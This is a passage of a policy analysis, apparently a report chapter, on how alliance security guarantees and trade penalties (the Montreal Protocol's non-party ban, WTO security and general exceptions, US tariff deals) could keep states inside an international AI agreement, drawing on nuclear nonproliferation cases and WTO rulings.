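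The American security guarantee was worth more to West Germany than to almost any other ally, because Soviet troops stood on its border and it relied on a large American army. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of the years 1954 to 1969, Gerzhoy (2015) concludes that offering protection was not always enough. The United States may also have needed to threaten military abandonment to persuade West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons. On this account, West Germany gave way because it had no other protector.

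West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. Other developments also help explain why it signed. A new chancellor, Willy Brandt, had taken office a month earlier and wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, which strongly favoured the treaty. NATO had also given West Germany a voice in nuclear planning, and American nuclear weapons remained on its territory.

Lanoszka is more sceptical about the American role and writes that the United States had severe difficulties in curbing West Germany's nuclear behaviour. He also points out that West Germany kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel. The United States had obtained a promise not to build weapons but, unlike in South Korea, it did not remove the technical means of building them.

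### The abandonment paradox

An ally usually wants nuclear weapons because it doubts that its protector will defend it, and a threat to leave confirms that doubt. Lanoszka asks how such a threat can reverse the ally's interest in nuclear weapons.

Some invented numbers show when the threat can work. Suppose American protection is worth 100 to country B, and a bomb of its own is worth 60 to B without that protection. If B builds the bomb, the United States leaves. If B abstains, it expects the protection to last with probability q, and has nothing if the protection fails. B therefore abstains if:

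100 × q > 60

If q, B's confidence in US protection, is 90%, abstaining is worth 90 and B gives up the bomb. If the United States withdraws troops as a warning, B becomes less confident in the protection that obeying was supposed to preserve. If q falls to 50% as a result, abstaining is worth only 50 and B builds the bomb.

The threat works best if B believes that the protector will certainly leave if B builds a bomb and will almost certainly stay if B doesn't. Schlesinger's visit to Seoul fits this reasoning. He gave Park assurances about troops and praised his ratification of the NPT, while Sneider threatened the reactor loan. South Korea had more to lose by provoking the Americans when they talked less about leaving.

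B may also need years to build a bomb, and an enemy might attack in the meantime. This risk lowers the value of the bomb below 60 and makes a threat of abandonment more effective against a country like West Germany, which had a powerful enemy next door. A state that already has most of the technology would be exposed for less time.

Lanoszka expects allies to judge a guarantee mainly by the number of soldiers stationed with them. Troops can fight, and they also give the protector some influence over the ally's military plans. A large unilateral withdrawal therefore does more damage than a vague statement, and the damage may be hard to repair. He thinks the protector's best remaining source of leverage is the ally's dependence on it for trade and technology, since withholding a loan doesn't make the ally less safe. The Ford administration used this leverage when it threatened to withhold the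 Kori-2 credits.

Pressuring an ally through the alliance can also give the ally leverage over its protector. Sneider wanted to propose delaying the French plant by two or three years while hinting that the United States understood South Korea's interest in a later weapons option. Habib and Lord warned that this could expose the United States to blackmail whenever it wanted to withdraw troops. Accepting the plant under American inspection carried a similar risk, because South Korea might demand a permanent American military presence in exchange for not using the plutonium.

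### What the statistics add

Judging by raw counts, American protection does not look like a reliable way to stop nuclear proliferation. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that at least considered nuclear weapons after 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. Five of fourteen NATO allies had considered them by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

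These counts don't show that guarantees cause proliferation. The United States tended to protect states with dangerous neighbours, and those states would have had reasons to want a bomb anyway. The Soviet Union also controlled its European allies more tightly than the United States controlled France. A fairer test compares states that faced similar threats, some with a guarantee and some without.

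Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber attempted such a comparison in a 2014 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Using statistical models of nuclear proliferation and a study of South Korea, they found that states with security guarantees were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This doesn't establish that threatening to remove protection also discourages states from pursuing them, and the South Korean case suggests that actually reducing protection can encourage a state to do so.

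Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, uses data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 to study economic and political penalties. Since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote such penalties into law, American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. States that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue a weapon after the laws took effect.

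A selection effect reconciles the two findings. Suppose ten states want a bomb, and eight of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. Those eight expect sanctions and never start. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead and continue despite sanctions. Counting only the sanctions the United States imposed would show two failures and no successes, even though the threat of sanctions prevented eight programmes.

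The timing of nuclear weapons programmes broadly supports the argument that fear of sanctions deters states from starting them. Nicholas Miller of Brown University, who makes that argument, reports that nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. However, other things changed at the same time. Scholars in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion object that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, and the export controls that suppliers adopted in the mid-1970s. A state that can't buy a reprocessing plant may give up whether or not it fears sanctions.

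Lanoszka points out that other governments may not have learned much from the South Korean and Taiwanese cases, because the United States pressed both quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. Miller's explanation relies more on the laws that Congress passed in public. Writing a link down publicly therefore has an advantage over a secret threat, which can influence only the ally that hears it.

Miller and Lanoszka both find that whether American pressure works depends on what the other state needs from the United States. Bell (2023) similarly traces the success of American policy to military, economic and civilian nuclear power. Miller and Lanoszka differ mainly over whether the threat of military abandonment adds anything to economic pressure. The cases of South Korea and Taiwan can't settle this, because both depended on the United States in all three areas.

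### New Zealand loses its guarantee

In New Zealand's case, the United States carried out the threat. New Zealand wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of its ports, not to acquire them. Its Labour government, elected in 1984, would admit only ships it could be confident were not carrying any. The American navy refused to confirm or deny what its ships carried, and in early 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*.

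The United States, New Zealand and Australia were allies under the 1951 ANZUS treaty, which doesn't mention port visits. The United States argued that its navy could not meet its alliance commitments without access to ports. It first cut back military exercises and intelligence sharing with New Zealand, then suspended its security obligations towards the country in August 1986.

New Zealand wrote its policy into law the following year. The main opposition party accepted the ban before it won the 1990 election, and the law is still in force. New Zealand faced no obvious enemy, so it had little day-to-day need for the guarantee, and many voters thought visits by nuclear-armed ships made the country less safe. The United States also chose not to restrict trade, which would have hurt New Zealand far more than losing the guarantee did.

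When the United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand, both countries kept their alliances with Australia, and the ANZUS treaty survived. American and New Zealand forces gradually resumed cooperation decades later, although New Zealand had not changed its anti-nuclear law. A protector can therefore suspend its guarantee to one ally without destroying its alliance with the others, but the ally may not concede anything in return.

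### Pakistan and the protector's other aims

Pakistan's case shows how tying aid to nuclear restraint can fail when the protector needs the other state. In 1979, the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan under laws that penalised countries for importing enrichment technology without full safeguards. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981, Congress allowed the president to waive the penalty, and the United States offered Pakistan a $3.2 billion aid package.

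Congress tried again in 1985 with the Pressler Amendment, which made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this until 1989, despite growing evidence that Pakistan was close to having one. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990, Bush declined to certify and aid stopped, but by then Pakistan had the nuclear capability it wanted.

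The penalty returned after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The United States waived it again in 2001, when it needed Pakistani help against the Taliban. Both times, the law let the president decide whether to waive the penalty, and another goal mattered more. Miller's selection effect doesn't remove this problem, because a state can learn from Pakistan's case that sanctions depend on what else the United States wants at the time.

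The Pressler Amendment came close to an automatic trigger, because aid would stop unless the president acted. But he only had to sign a certificate to keep aid going, and he was the one who judged whether its conditions were met. Drafters who want a default like this to hold would have to give that judgement to someone who does not also manage the rest of the relationship with the recipient country.

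### Doubts about American protection since 2025

This leverage depends on allies believing that the United States will protect them if they comply. That belief has weakened. In March 2025, the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. That month, French president Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss how France's nuclear weapons could help protect other European countries. Friedrich Merz, soon to become Germany's chancellor, wanted such talks with France and Britain, and Polish prime minister Donald Tusk said Poland should consider options involving nuclear weapons.

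France and Britain agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which remain under separate national control. These plans mostly concern protection by another European state, so they don't require Germany or Poland to leave the NPT. But they would reduce American leverage even if nobody built a new bomb, because an ally with a second protector has less to lose when the United States threatens to leave. President Trump's threats over Greenland in January 2026 gave European governments another reason to look for a second protector.

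Polls in South Korea regularly find that about 70% or more of the public wants the country to have its own nuclear weapons. In April 2023 the United States tried to strengthen its guarantee by giving South Korea a larger part in nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT in return. The two governments were unusually open about the long-standing bargain in which allies forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for American protection.

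American policy on South Korean nuclear technology has since loosened. In a joint statement of November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea for peaceful purposes, and approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. Fifty years earlier, the Ford administration had risked a serious quarrel to keep a small reprocessing plant out of the country. If South Korea acquired enrichment and reprocessing facilities, it would need less time to build a nuclear weapon, and threatening to withdraw American troops would become more dangerous.

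### Which states an AI link could reach

A security guarantee could help keep some important states in an AI agreement. South Korea makes memory chips for AI systems, Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, and the Netherlands and Japan supply machines and materials for making them. All depend on the United States for much of their security. Britain and France would be harder to influence because they have nuclear weapons, though Britain relies on American missiles to carry its warheads.

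The United States needs these suppliers too. If it withdrew protection from Taiwan over an AI dispute, it might lose access to the factories it most wanted to control. The threat would probably be more believable against an ally less important to the AI industry, but keeping that ally in the agreement would also matter less.

The abandonment paradox applies to AI as well. An ally that loses American troops has more reason to want powerful military AI, which is what the agreement was meant to limit. The United States could avoid this by keeping the basic guarantee in place and withholding benefits such as joint weapons research, access to military AI systems or finance for data centres. Like the Kori-2 loan, these are benefits an ally could lose without becoming an easier target.

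The United States can offer nuclear guarantees to allies that give up their own nuclear weapons because the NPT lets it keep its arsenal. An AI agreement might instead impose the same limits on everyone. The United States would then have no superior AI system with which to protect its allies, and would have to persuade them that its existing forces could deal with a state that had left the agreement and built one.

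Tying security guarantees to membership can't keep the protector in the agreement. If the United States left the AI agreement, no stronger state could respond by withdrawing a guarantee from it. Its allies could close American bases or share less intelligence, but those that feel most threatened would weaken their own defence by doing so. If the link remained in force, an ally could also lose its protection for leaving an agreement that its protector had already left. The drafters could prevent this by specifying that the link ends as soon as the protector withdraws.

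The United States cannot use this leverage on China, which has no American guarantee to lose. China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, and China is the stronger partner. Russia has its own nuclear weapons and does not rely on a protector either. Alliance pressure could keep American allies in an AI agreement with China, but keeping China in would require benefits that it receives from the other members, such as trade and technology.

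## Trade measures against states outside an agreement, and WTO law

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, forbids its members to trade in certain chemicals with any non-party, meaning a state that never joined or has left. This penalty is part of the treaty itself, whereas EU and Swiss partners wrote their links into trade agreements. An AI agreement could restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way, but most of its members would also belong to the WTO, whose rules forbid many such penalties unless an exception applies.

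### How the Montreal Protocol's ban works

The treaty limits and then phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-destroying chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and solvents. Under the current text of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, members had to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting them to non-parties in January 1993. Later paragraphs cover more chemicals and some products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Members must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and may not subsidise exports of equipment that would help a non-party produce them.

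The treaty also required members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the members decided this wasn't feasible, because a customs officer can't tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty with software or drug designs that a company produced using an AI system trained above the limit.

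No member has left the Montreal Protocol, though any member can leave with one year's notice once it has spent four years under the treaty's first limits. The protocol's ban on trading controlled substances with non-parties would then apply to it without a vote.

The members can exempt a non-party from the ban if they determine at a meeting that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules and has submitted data to prove it. A state could therefore leave the treaty, keep to the limits and continue trading, much as a state outside the NPT can still qualify for American reactors if it accepts full safeguards. An AI agreement could make the same exception for B if B let inspectors into its data centres.

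The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties also avoids a weakness in the EU–Mercosur climate clause, under which a state could reject later amendments to the Paris Agreement and keep its trade benefits. Under the Protocol, a state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, a state that refused a tighter cap on training runs could lose access to the chips the new cap was meant to control, even if it remained bound by the old cap.

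### Whether the ban brought states in

The Montreal Protocol began with 46 members, including all the major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and had universal membership by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, gives much of the credit to its trade ban. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he says the protocol limited free-riding, unlike the Paris Agreement.

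His argument depends on how many states have joined. Suppose that staying outside the treaty saves country B 10 a year, and that each member market closed to its refrigerators costs it 1. B would stay out of a treaty with five members but join one with more than ten. When almost every state belongs, a state that left alone would lose nearly all its export markets. A large economy that left with several partners would lose much less, because they could still trade with one another.

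The threat was also easy to believe, because carrying it out benefited the members. If they had kept buying CFCs from non-parties, factories would have moved there, so the ban protected the members' industries as well as the ozone layer. A chip ban would partly benefit the members too. It would slow B's training runs, which the remaining members want, but A's chip makers would lose a customer.

Others give the ban a smaller role. Brack, in *Trade and the Montreal Protocol*, found that the negotiators later disagreed about the ban's purpose. Some thought it was mainly meant to bring in as many states as possible, while others saw wider membership as a side effect of rules meant to stop industries from moving. Brack nevertheless concludes that the trade provisions contributed significantly to the treaty's membership.

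The other main inducement was money. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, and those countries had ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for financial help. Companies were also finding substitutes for CFCs, which made joining cheaper every year. Every state eventually joined, so researchers can't compare the members with states that stayed out for good. The trade ban probably mattered most to countries that exported manufactured goods, such as South Korea, while the fund mattered more to China and India.

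Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that the same method would work for the climate and warns that strong trade restrictions may lack "credibility and legitimacy". CFCs were in relatively few goods, but almost everything takes energy to make, so restrictions based on emissions could disrupt most of a country's trade. Advanced AI chips are closer to CFCs in this respect, because a few companies make them and customs officers can identify them.

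Some treaties restrict trade with non-parties less than the Montreal Protocol does. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) compares the Protocol with two of them, the treaty on endangered species and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Members may trade in endangered species with a non-party that issues comparable permits. The Basel Convention forbids trade in waste with non-parties, but lets a member make a separate agreement with one if that agreement protects the environment equally well. The United States never ratified the Basel Convention and still trades waste with other rich countries under such an agreement. If an AI agreement had a similar exception, a powerful state that left could ask its main suppliers for the same treatment.

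### The rules a trade penalty would break

The WTO's main treaty on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its Article I contains the most-favoured-nation rule, under which a member that gives one country's goods an advantage must give it to the same goods from every other member. The rule covers exports as well as imports, so A would breach it by selling chips freely to Japan while refusing to sell them to B. Under Article II, members may not charge tariffs above the maximum rates they have promised. Article XI forbids members to ban or ration imports or exports, though they may tax both.

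The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) also has a most-favoured-nation rule, which applies to all services except those that a member exempted in advance. The duty to let foreign companies into a market covers only the kinds of service that each member has listed. If A has not listed AI services, it can close its market to all foreign suppliers, but generally not to B's suppliers alone.

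B would keep these rights after leaving the AI agreement, because they come from its membership of the WTO. B probably could not sign them away in advance. In a 2015 dispute between Guatemala and Peru over farm tariffs, the WTO's appeal judges said that members who want to depart from WTO rules between themselves must use the procedures in the WTO agreements, such as waivers. A clause in the AI agreement accepting trade penalties would therefore be a weak defence if B challenged those penalties at the WTO.

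Nobody has tested the Montreal Protocol's ban against these rules. GATT's secretariat advised the negotiators that an exception could cover it, and almost every WTO member now belongs to the treaty, so almost no state outside it could complain. A WTO member that left an AI agreement could complain at once, but Iran and North Korea could not, since neither belongs to the WTO.

### General exceptions and the shrimp case

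Article XX of the GATT permits measures that would otherwise break the agreement's rules if they serve one of the public aims it lists, such as protecting human life or health or conserving exhaustible natural resources. The article's opening words also prohibit measures that discriminate unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that are disguised restrictions on trade.

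*US–Shrimp* is the leading case on using trade to influence other countries' policies. Shrimp nets also drown sea turtles, so the United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't require escape hatches in the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body, which hears appeals from dispute panels, ruled that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. The United States had required every country to adopt essentially its own rules, without considering whether other methods worked as well. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate one with the four complainants. It had also given Caribbean countries three years to adapt, but the complainants only four months.

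The United States then agreed to accept any programme that protected turtles comparably well, and opened talks with the Asian countries. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before it restricted imports.

*US–Shrimp* suggests that members of an AI agreement should penalise B for what it does rather than for leaving. Exempting non-parties that comply, as the Montreal Protocol does, would help show that a penalty wasn't arbitrary. The ruling also suggests that members should offer B talks during its notice period and give it as much time to adapt as they would give any other state.

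States imposing a trade measure would still have to show that it fits one of the listed aims. The most likely aim is protecting human life, for which the measure must be "necessary". A panel would weigh how much the measure reduces the danger against the trade it blocks, and ask whether a milder measure would be enough. Disagreement among experts about AI risk would not rule out this defence. When the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos in 2001, it said that governments may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources.

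### The security exception

Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed situations. The list, reproduced in the Jean Monnet Program's teaching materials *Security Exceptions* (2025), covers nuclear materials, trade in arms and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Suppliers who cut off nuclear fuel after a state leaves the NPT can rely on the first item, but the list has no equivalent item for AI.

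For decades governments disagreed about whether the words "it considers" let the state invoking the exception decide for itself whether it applied. The first panel to rule on this heard a complaint by Ukraine against Russia. From 2014, Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail, and in 2016 it forced lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to go through Belarus. Some goods could not cross Russia without special permission. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision.

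In the WTO's *Russia* (2019), which lawyers usually call *Russia–Traffic in Transit*, the panel rejected that argument but still ruled for Russia. It divided the exception into parts:

| Question | Who decides | What the panel asks |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel | Whether one existed as a matter of fact |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Whether the dates match |
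| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith | Whether it has described them well enough |
| Do the measures relate to those interests? | The state, in good faith | Whether the connection is at least plausible |
| Were the measures necessary? | The state | Nothing |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Even serious political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defence, military interests or public order. The United States proposed the original wording in the 1940s with its own position between 1939 and 1941 in mind, when it was not yet at war but was already restricting trade to protect its security.

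Russia was reluctant to name the emergency, and at one hearing it asked the panel to consider a "hypothetical" country whose neighbour suffered unrest and lost control of its border. The panel thought this description was just enough, because the UN General Assembly had recognised the conflict with Ukraine as an armed one. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely a state must explain which interests are at risk. A state may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest.

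The panel also said it did not matter who had caused the emergency. Russia could rely on the exception even though the General Assembly had affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity after Russia annexed Crimea. A state that left an AI agreement and provoked a crisis could therefore use the crisis to justify its own restrictions, perhaps on exports of minerals used to make chips.

### The American cases of 2022

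In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports threatened its national security. Several countries complained to the WTO. The panel that heard China's complaint found that the tariffs broke American promises under Article II, and that exempting steel and aluminium from Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea broke the most-favoured-nation rule (WTO, 2022).

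The United States argued that a worldwide surplus of steelmaking capacity was the emergency, and cited statements by the G7 and the OECD. Governments had expressed serious concern about the surplus in those statements, but had also covered many other economic topics. The panel required tensions of a "certain gravity or severity" (quoted in JD Supra's *Dispute resolution at the WTO*) and concluded that the United States had not shown such an emergency.

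A second case concerned origin labels. After China tightened its control over Hong Kong, the United States required goods made there to be labelled "China" from November 2020. Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained that no other member's goods had to carry another member's name. The WTO panel agreed (WTO, 2022). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds*, the panel wrote that the situation in Hong Kong "has not escalated to a threshold of requisite gravity".

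B's lawful exit from an AI agreement would probably not be an emergency by itself, because it resembles a political difference, even if it alarms the other members. Those members would have a stronger case for calling it an emergency if B left during a military confrontation, or announced that it would train AI systems for its armed forces without limits. They could also prepare for the dispute by stating in the AI agreement that unrestrained AI development threatens international security. That statement wouldn't bind a WTO panel, but B would find it awkward to contest after signing it.

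### Security Council decisions, waivers and tariff preferences

Article XXI also protects measures that a state takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain international peace. If the Security Council ordered every state to stop selling chips to B, WTO rules would allow them to comply. The order would have to be binding, unlike the terms that Resolution 1887 recommends to nuclear suppliers. The United States, China and the other three permanent members can each veto an order, so this route could work only against a state outside the five that none of them wanted to protect.

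WTO members can also ask for a waiver, which suspends a rule for a limited time. They did this for the Kimberley Process, a scheme that certifies rough diamonds to keep rebel armies from selling them to finance wars. Its participants may not trade rough diamonds with anyone outside the scheme. In 2003 the WTO's General Council waived the most-favoured-nation rule and the ban on trade restrictions for participants that had asked, and it has renewed the waiver since.

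The diamond scheme also provides evidence on the effects of exclusion. In 2004 it removed the Republic of the Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. The country lost its lawful export market, reformed its controls and returned in 2007. It was a small exporter facing a nearly complete ban, and these are about the most favourable conditions for a penalty of this kind.

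WTO rules allow three-quarters of the members (125 of 166) to approve a waiver. In practice, members nearly always decide by consensus, so a WTO member outside the AI treaty could block a waiver allowing trade measures against it. The treaty's members would do better to request the waiver when they sign, while every major power still supports the treaty. They would also have to renew the waiver regularly, and each renewal would give any dissatisfied WTO member something to bargain with.

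WTO rules let rich countries charge lower tariffs on goods from developing countries without extending them to all WTO members, provided the scheme does not discriminate. In *EC–Tariff Preferences* (2004), India challenged extra tariff cuts that the EU gave to Pakistan and eleven Latin American countries to help them fight illegal drugs. The Appellate Body ruled that the EU could treat developing countries differently if their development needs differed, but had to treat all those with the same need alike. The EU's scheme failed this test because it used a closed list of countries with no criteria for joining or leaving it.

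The EU then opened its extra preferences to any vulnerable developing country that ratified and applied a set of international conventions. It could add an AI agreement to that set, but it would have to explain what development need the agreement meets. A poor country with no data centres might reasonably reply that it has no such need.

### Four penalties for leaving an AI agreement

Suppose B has lawfully left the AI agreement, and both A and B belong to the WTO. The table ranks four penalties A is considering, from the safest under WTO law to the riskiest.

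| Penalty | Rule it would break | Best defence | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| End B's free trade preferences | Probably none | A needs no defence | Low |
| Stop chip exports to B | Articles I and XI of the GATT | Military supply, or an emergency | Medium |
| Bar B's AI services | Most-favoured-nation rule for services, and possibly market access | Public order or safety, or an emergency | Medium to high |
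| Put a tariff on all B's goods | Articles I and II of the GATT | An emergency | High |

#### Ending free trade preferences

A free trade agreement is an exception to the most-favoured-nation rule. WTO law allows A and B to charge each other lower tariffs than they charge other WTO members, but it doesn't oblige them to continue. If A ends the agreement under the agreement's terms, B's goods face the same tariffs as those of any other WTO member, and B has no right under WTO law to better treatment.

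Partial suspension is slightly less secure. Article XXIV of the GATT permits a free trade agreement only if it covers "substantially all the trade" between the partners. If A restored ordinary tariffs on most of B's goods and kept the preferences on the rest, a third country could argue that what remained of the agreement no longer met this requirement. A short or narrow suspension is unlikely to provoke that complaint.

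The main drawback is that ordinary tariffs are often low. Suppose B sells A goods worth 100 billion a year, and the ordinary tariff on them averages 3%. Ending the preferences would add at most 3 billion in duties, while a 25% tariff would add up to 25 billion. Most chips already enter the main markets duty-free under a separate WTO deal on information technology, so the penalty would hardly affect them. The United States and China also couldn't use this penalty against each other, because they have no free trade agreement.

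#### Stopping chip exports

A chip ban aimed at B would almost certainly break Articles I and XI, so its legality would depend on whether an exception applies. The exception for goods that supply a military establishment suits chips well, because it doesn't require an emergency and covers indirect supply. A could show that B's armed forces use systems trained on such chips, but B would answer that most of the chips go to ordinary companies. No panel has settled how much civilian trade a government may stop because some of it might help an army.

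A could lower the risk by limiting the ban to chips powerful enough for training runs above the agreed limit, and by selling those chips to B if B accepted inspection. That would bring the measure closer to what the Appellate Body approved in *US–Shrimp* and give A a second defence under Article XX.

#### Barring AI services

A ban on B's AI services would favour every other country's suppliers over B's. If A had listed the relevant computer services, the ban might also break A's promise to open that market to foreign companies. Old lists can cover new technology in ways governments didn't expect. In 2005 the Appellate Body found that the United States had opened its market to foreign online gambling when it listed "other recreational services" in the early 1990s.

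The GATS has exceptions for public order, health and security that resemble those for goods. The military supply defence would be weaker than for chips, because consumers in A who use B's chatbots do not supply B's army. A might do better with a safety rule that barred any AI system trained above the limit or without inspection, wherever it came from. B's companies would then lose access because of how they trained their systems, and the legal risk could be lower than for the chip ban. But A would have to apply the rule to its own companies too. In the gambling case, the American defence failed partly because a US law appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races online.

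Another option is to tax B's services. From 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, but that commitment lapsed on 30 March 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). By May, 60 members had agreed to keep charging no such duties among themselves. If B had also signed, those 60 would have less freedom to tax it. A duty on B alone would still raise the most-favoured-nation problem.

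#### A tariff on all goods

This is the hardest of the four to defend, because most of the goods have nothing to do with AI. Blocking B's furniture does not make anyone safer from an AI system, so Article XX offers little help. Furniture isn't a military supply either, so A would need to prove an emergency. If it could, the test in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* would be fairly easy to pass, since A would decide for itself whether the tariff was necessary and would only have to show a plausible connection with its security.

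Governments have used this defence in wartime, a far more serious situation than a state's lawful exit from an AI agreement. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the EU, Japan and others withdrew most-favoured-nation treatment from Russian goods, citing their essential security interests.

The United States now imposes broad tariffs in peacetime for other reasons. Brazil is challenging a 25% American duty on Brazilian goods, with some exemptions, and a further 12.5% duty that the United States links to forced labour. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on 24 November. Under WTO rules, a country can block only the first request, so Brazil can obtain a panel if it asks again.

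### How far these rules restrain governments in late 2026

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges. At the November meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to begin filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused, saying that the judges had created obligations the members never agreed to. *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the WTO's General Council ended a two-day meeting in October without concrete decisions on reform.

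WTO panels still issue rulings, but the losing side can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. In September 2026, Mail & Guardian put the number of these appeals "into the void" at 25. On 30 January 2026, a panel found that American tax credits for clean energy discriminated against foreign goods (discussed in Zhou, 2026, *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*). According to Kanth (2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*), the United States appealed in February, around the time it blocked the appointment of new judges for the 95th time.

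WTO director-general Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala says it is a myth that the organization's dispute system doesn't function. According to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), members have brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis of the Appellate Body, and many losing governments choose not to appeal.

The United States rejects the authority of WTO panels over security claims. In a statement on its steel tariffs, the United States (2018) said that a panel could only note that it had invoked Article XXI. Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China* reports that, after losing the labelling case in 2022, the United States said it would keep the labels and would not "cede" its judgement on security to the WTO. In January 2023 it appealed both the steel and labelling rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which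 was not functioning and could not hear the appeals. According to Hong Kong Watch (2026), the national emergency behind US policy on Hong Kong expired only on 14 July 2026, following trade talks with China. Diplomacy thus seems to have influenced the United States more than the labelling ruling did.

Chip controls are already in dispute at the WTO. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and in December China requested consultations, the first stage of a case. China cited the most-favoured-nation rule, the ban on export restrictions, and rules on services, investment and patents, according to *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* from the US Trade Representative (USTR). In January 2026, USTR still described the case as pending and listed no step after February 2023, so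 China had apparently not pressed for a panel to rule on it. China may prefer to leave the complaint open, since it could lose and couldn't enforce a ruling in its favour.

Even a fully working system would be slow for this purpose. The steel panels took four years, and WTO remedies generally don't compensate a country for trade it lost before the ruling. If A stopped selling chips when B left, B could go without them during its most important years of AI development and receive nothing for the delay even if it won. The rules therefore do little to reduce what B would lose by leaving.

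They also do little to stop B from retaliating. China answered the American steel tariffs with tariffs of its own, and a WTO panel later found that these broke WTO rules too, as CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes. A penalty for leaving an AI agreement could lead to the same exchange, in which both sides break the rules without waiting for a ruling.

WTO rules bind some governments more tightly than others. In 2020, the EU, China, Brazil and other members set up an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals between them. Japan joined in 2023, but the United States remains outside. If China left an AI agreement and the United States banned chip exports to it, the United States could block an unfavourable ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. If the EU and Japan, which supply essential chip-making machines and materials,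 imposed a similar ban, any appeal would go to arbitrators whose decision they have promised to accept as final. If they lost and kept the ban, China could obtain permission to retaliate. They therefore have a stronger reason than the United States to write a narrow ban with an exception for states that accept inspection.

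## US trade and technology deals with security conditions

In 2025 and 2026 the United States made deals that tied lower tariffs and access to advanced chips to whether its partners followed American security policy, especially towards China. The president made most of these deals without a vote in Congress, and their country-by-country tariffs depart from the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule. Within months, an American court ruling, a vote in Europe and new American demands had tested whether several of the deals would last.

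### Tariff relief in return for alignment

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs at a different rate for each country. His government then offered lower rates to countries that signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. *Reciprocal in Name Only* (Appleton, 2026) counts nine such agreements by June 2026, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan.

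Appleton, a trade lawyer and a critic of the agreements, reports that the phrase "Indonesia shall" appears more than 200 times in the US agreement with Indonesia and "United States shall" only nine times. The partner country has to change its laws and regulations, while the United States lowers a tariff that the president set by executive order and can change with another order.

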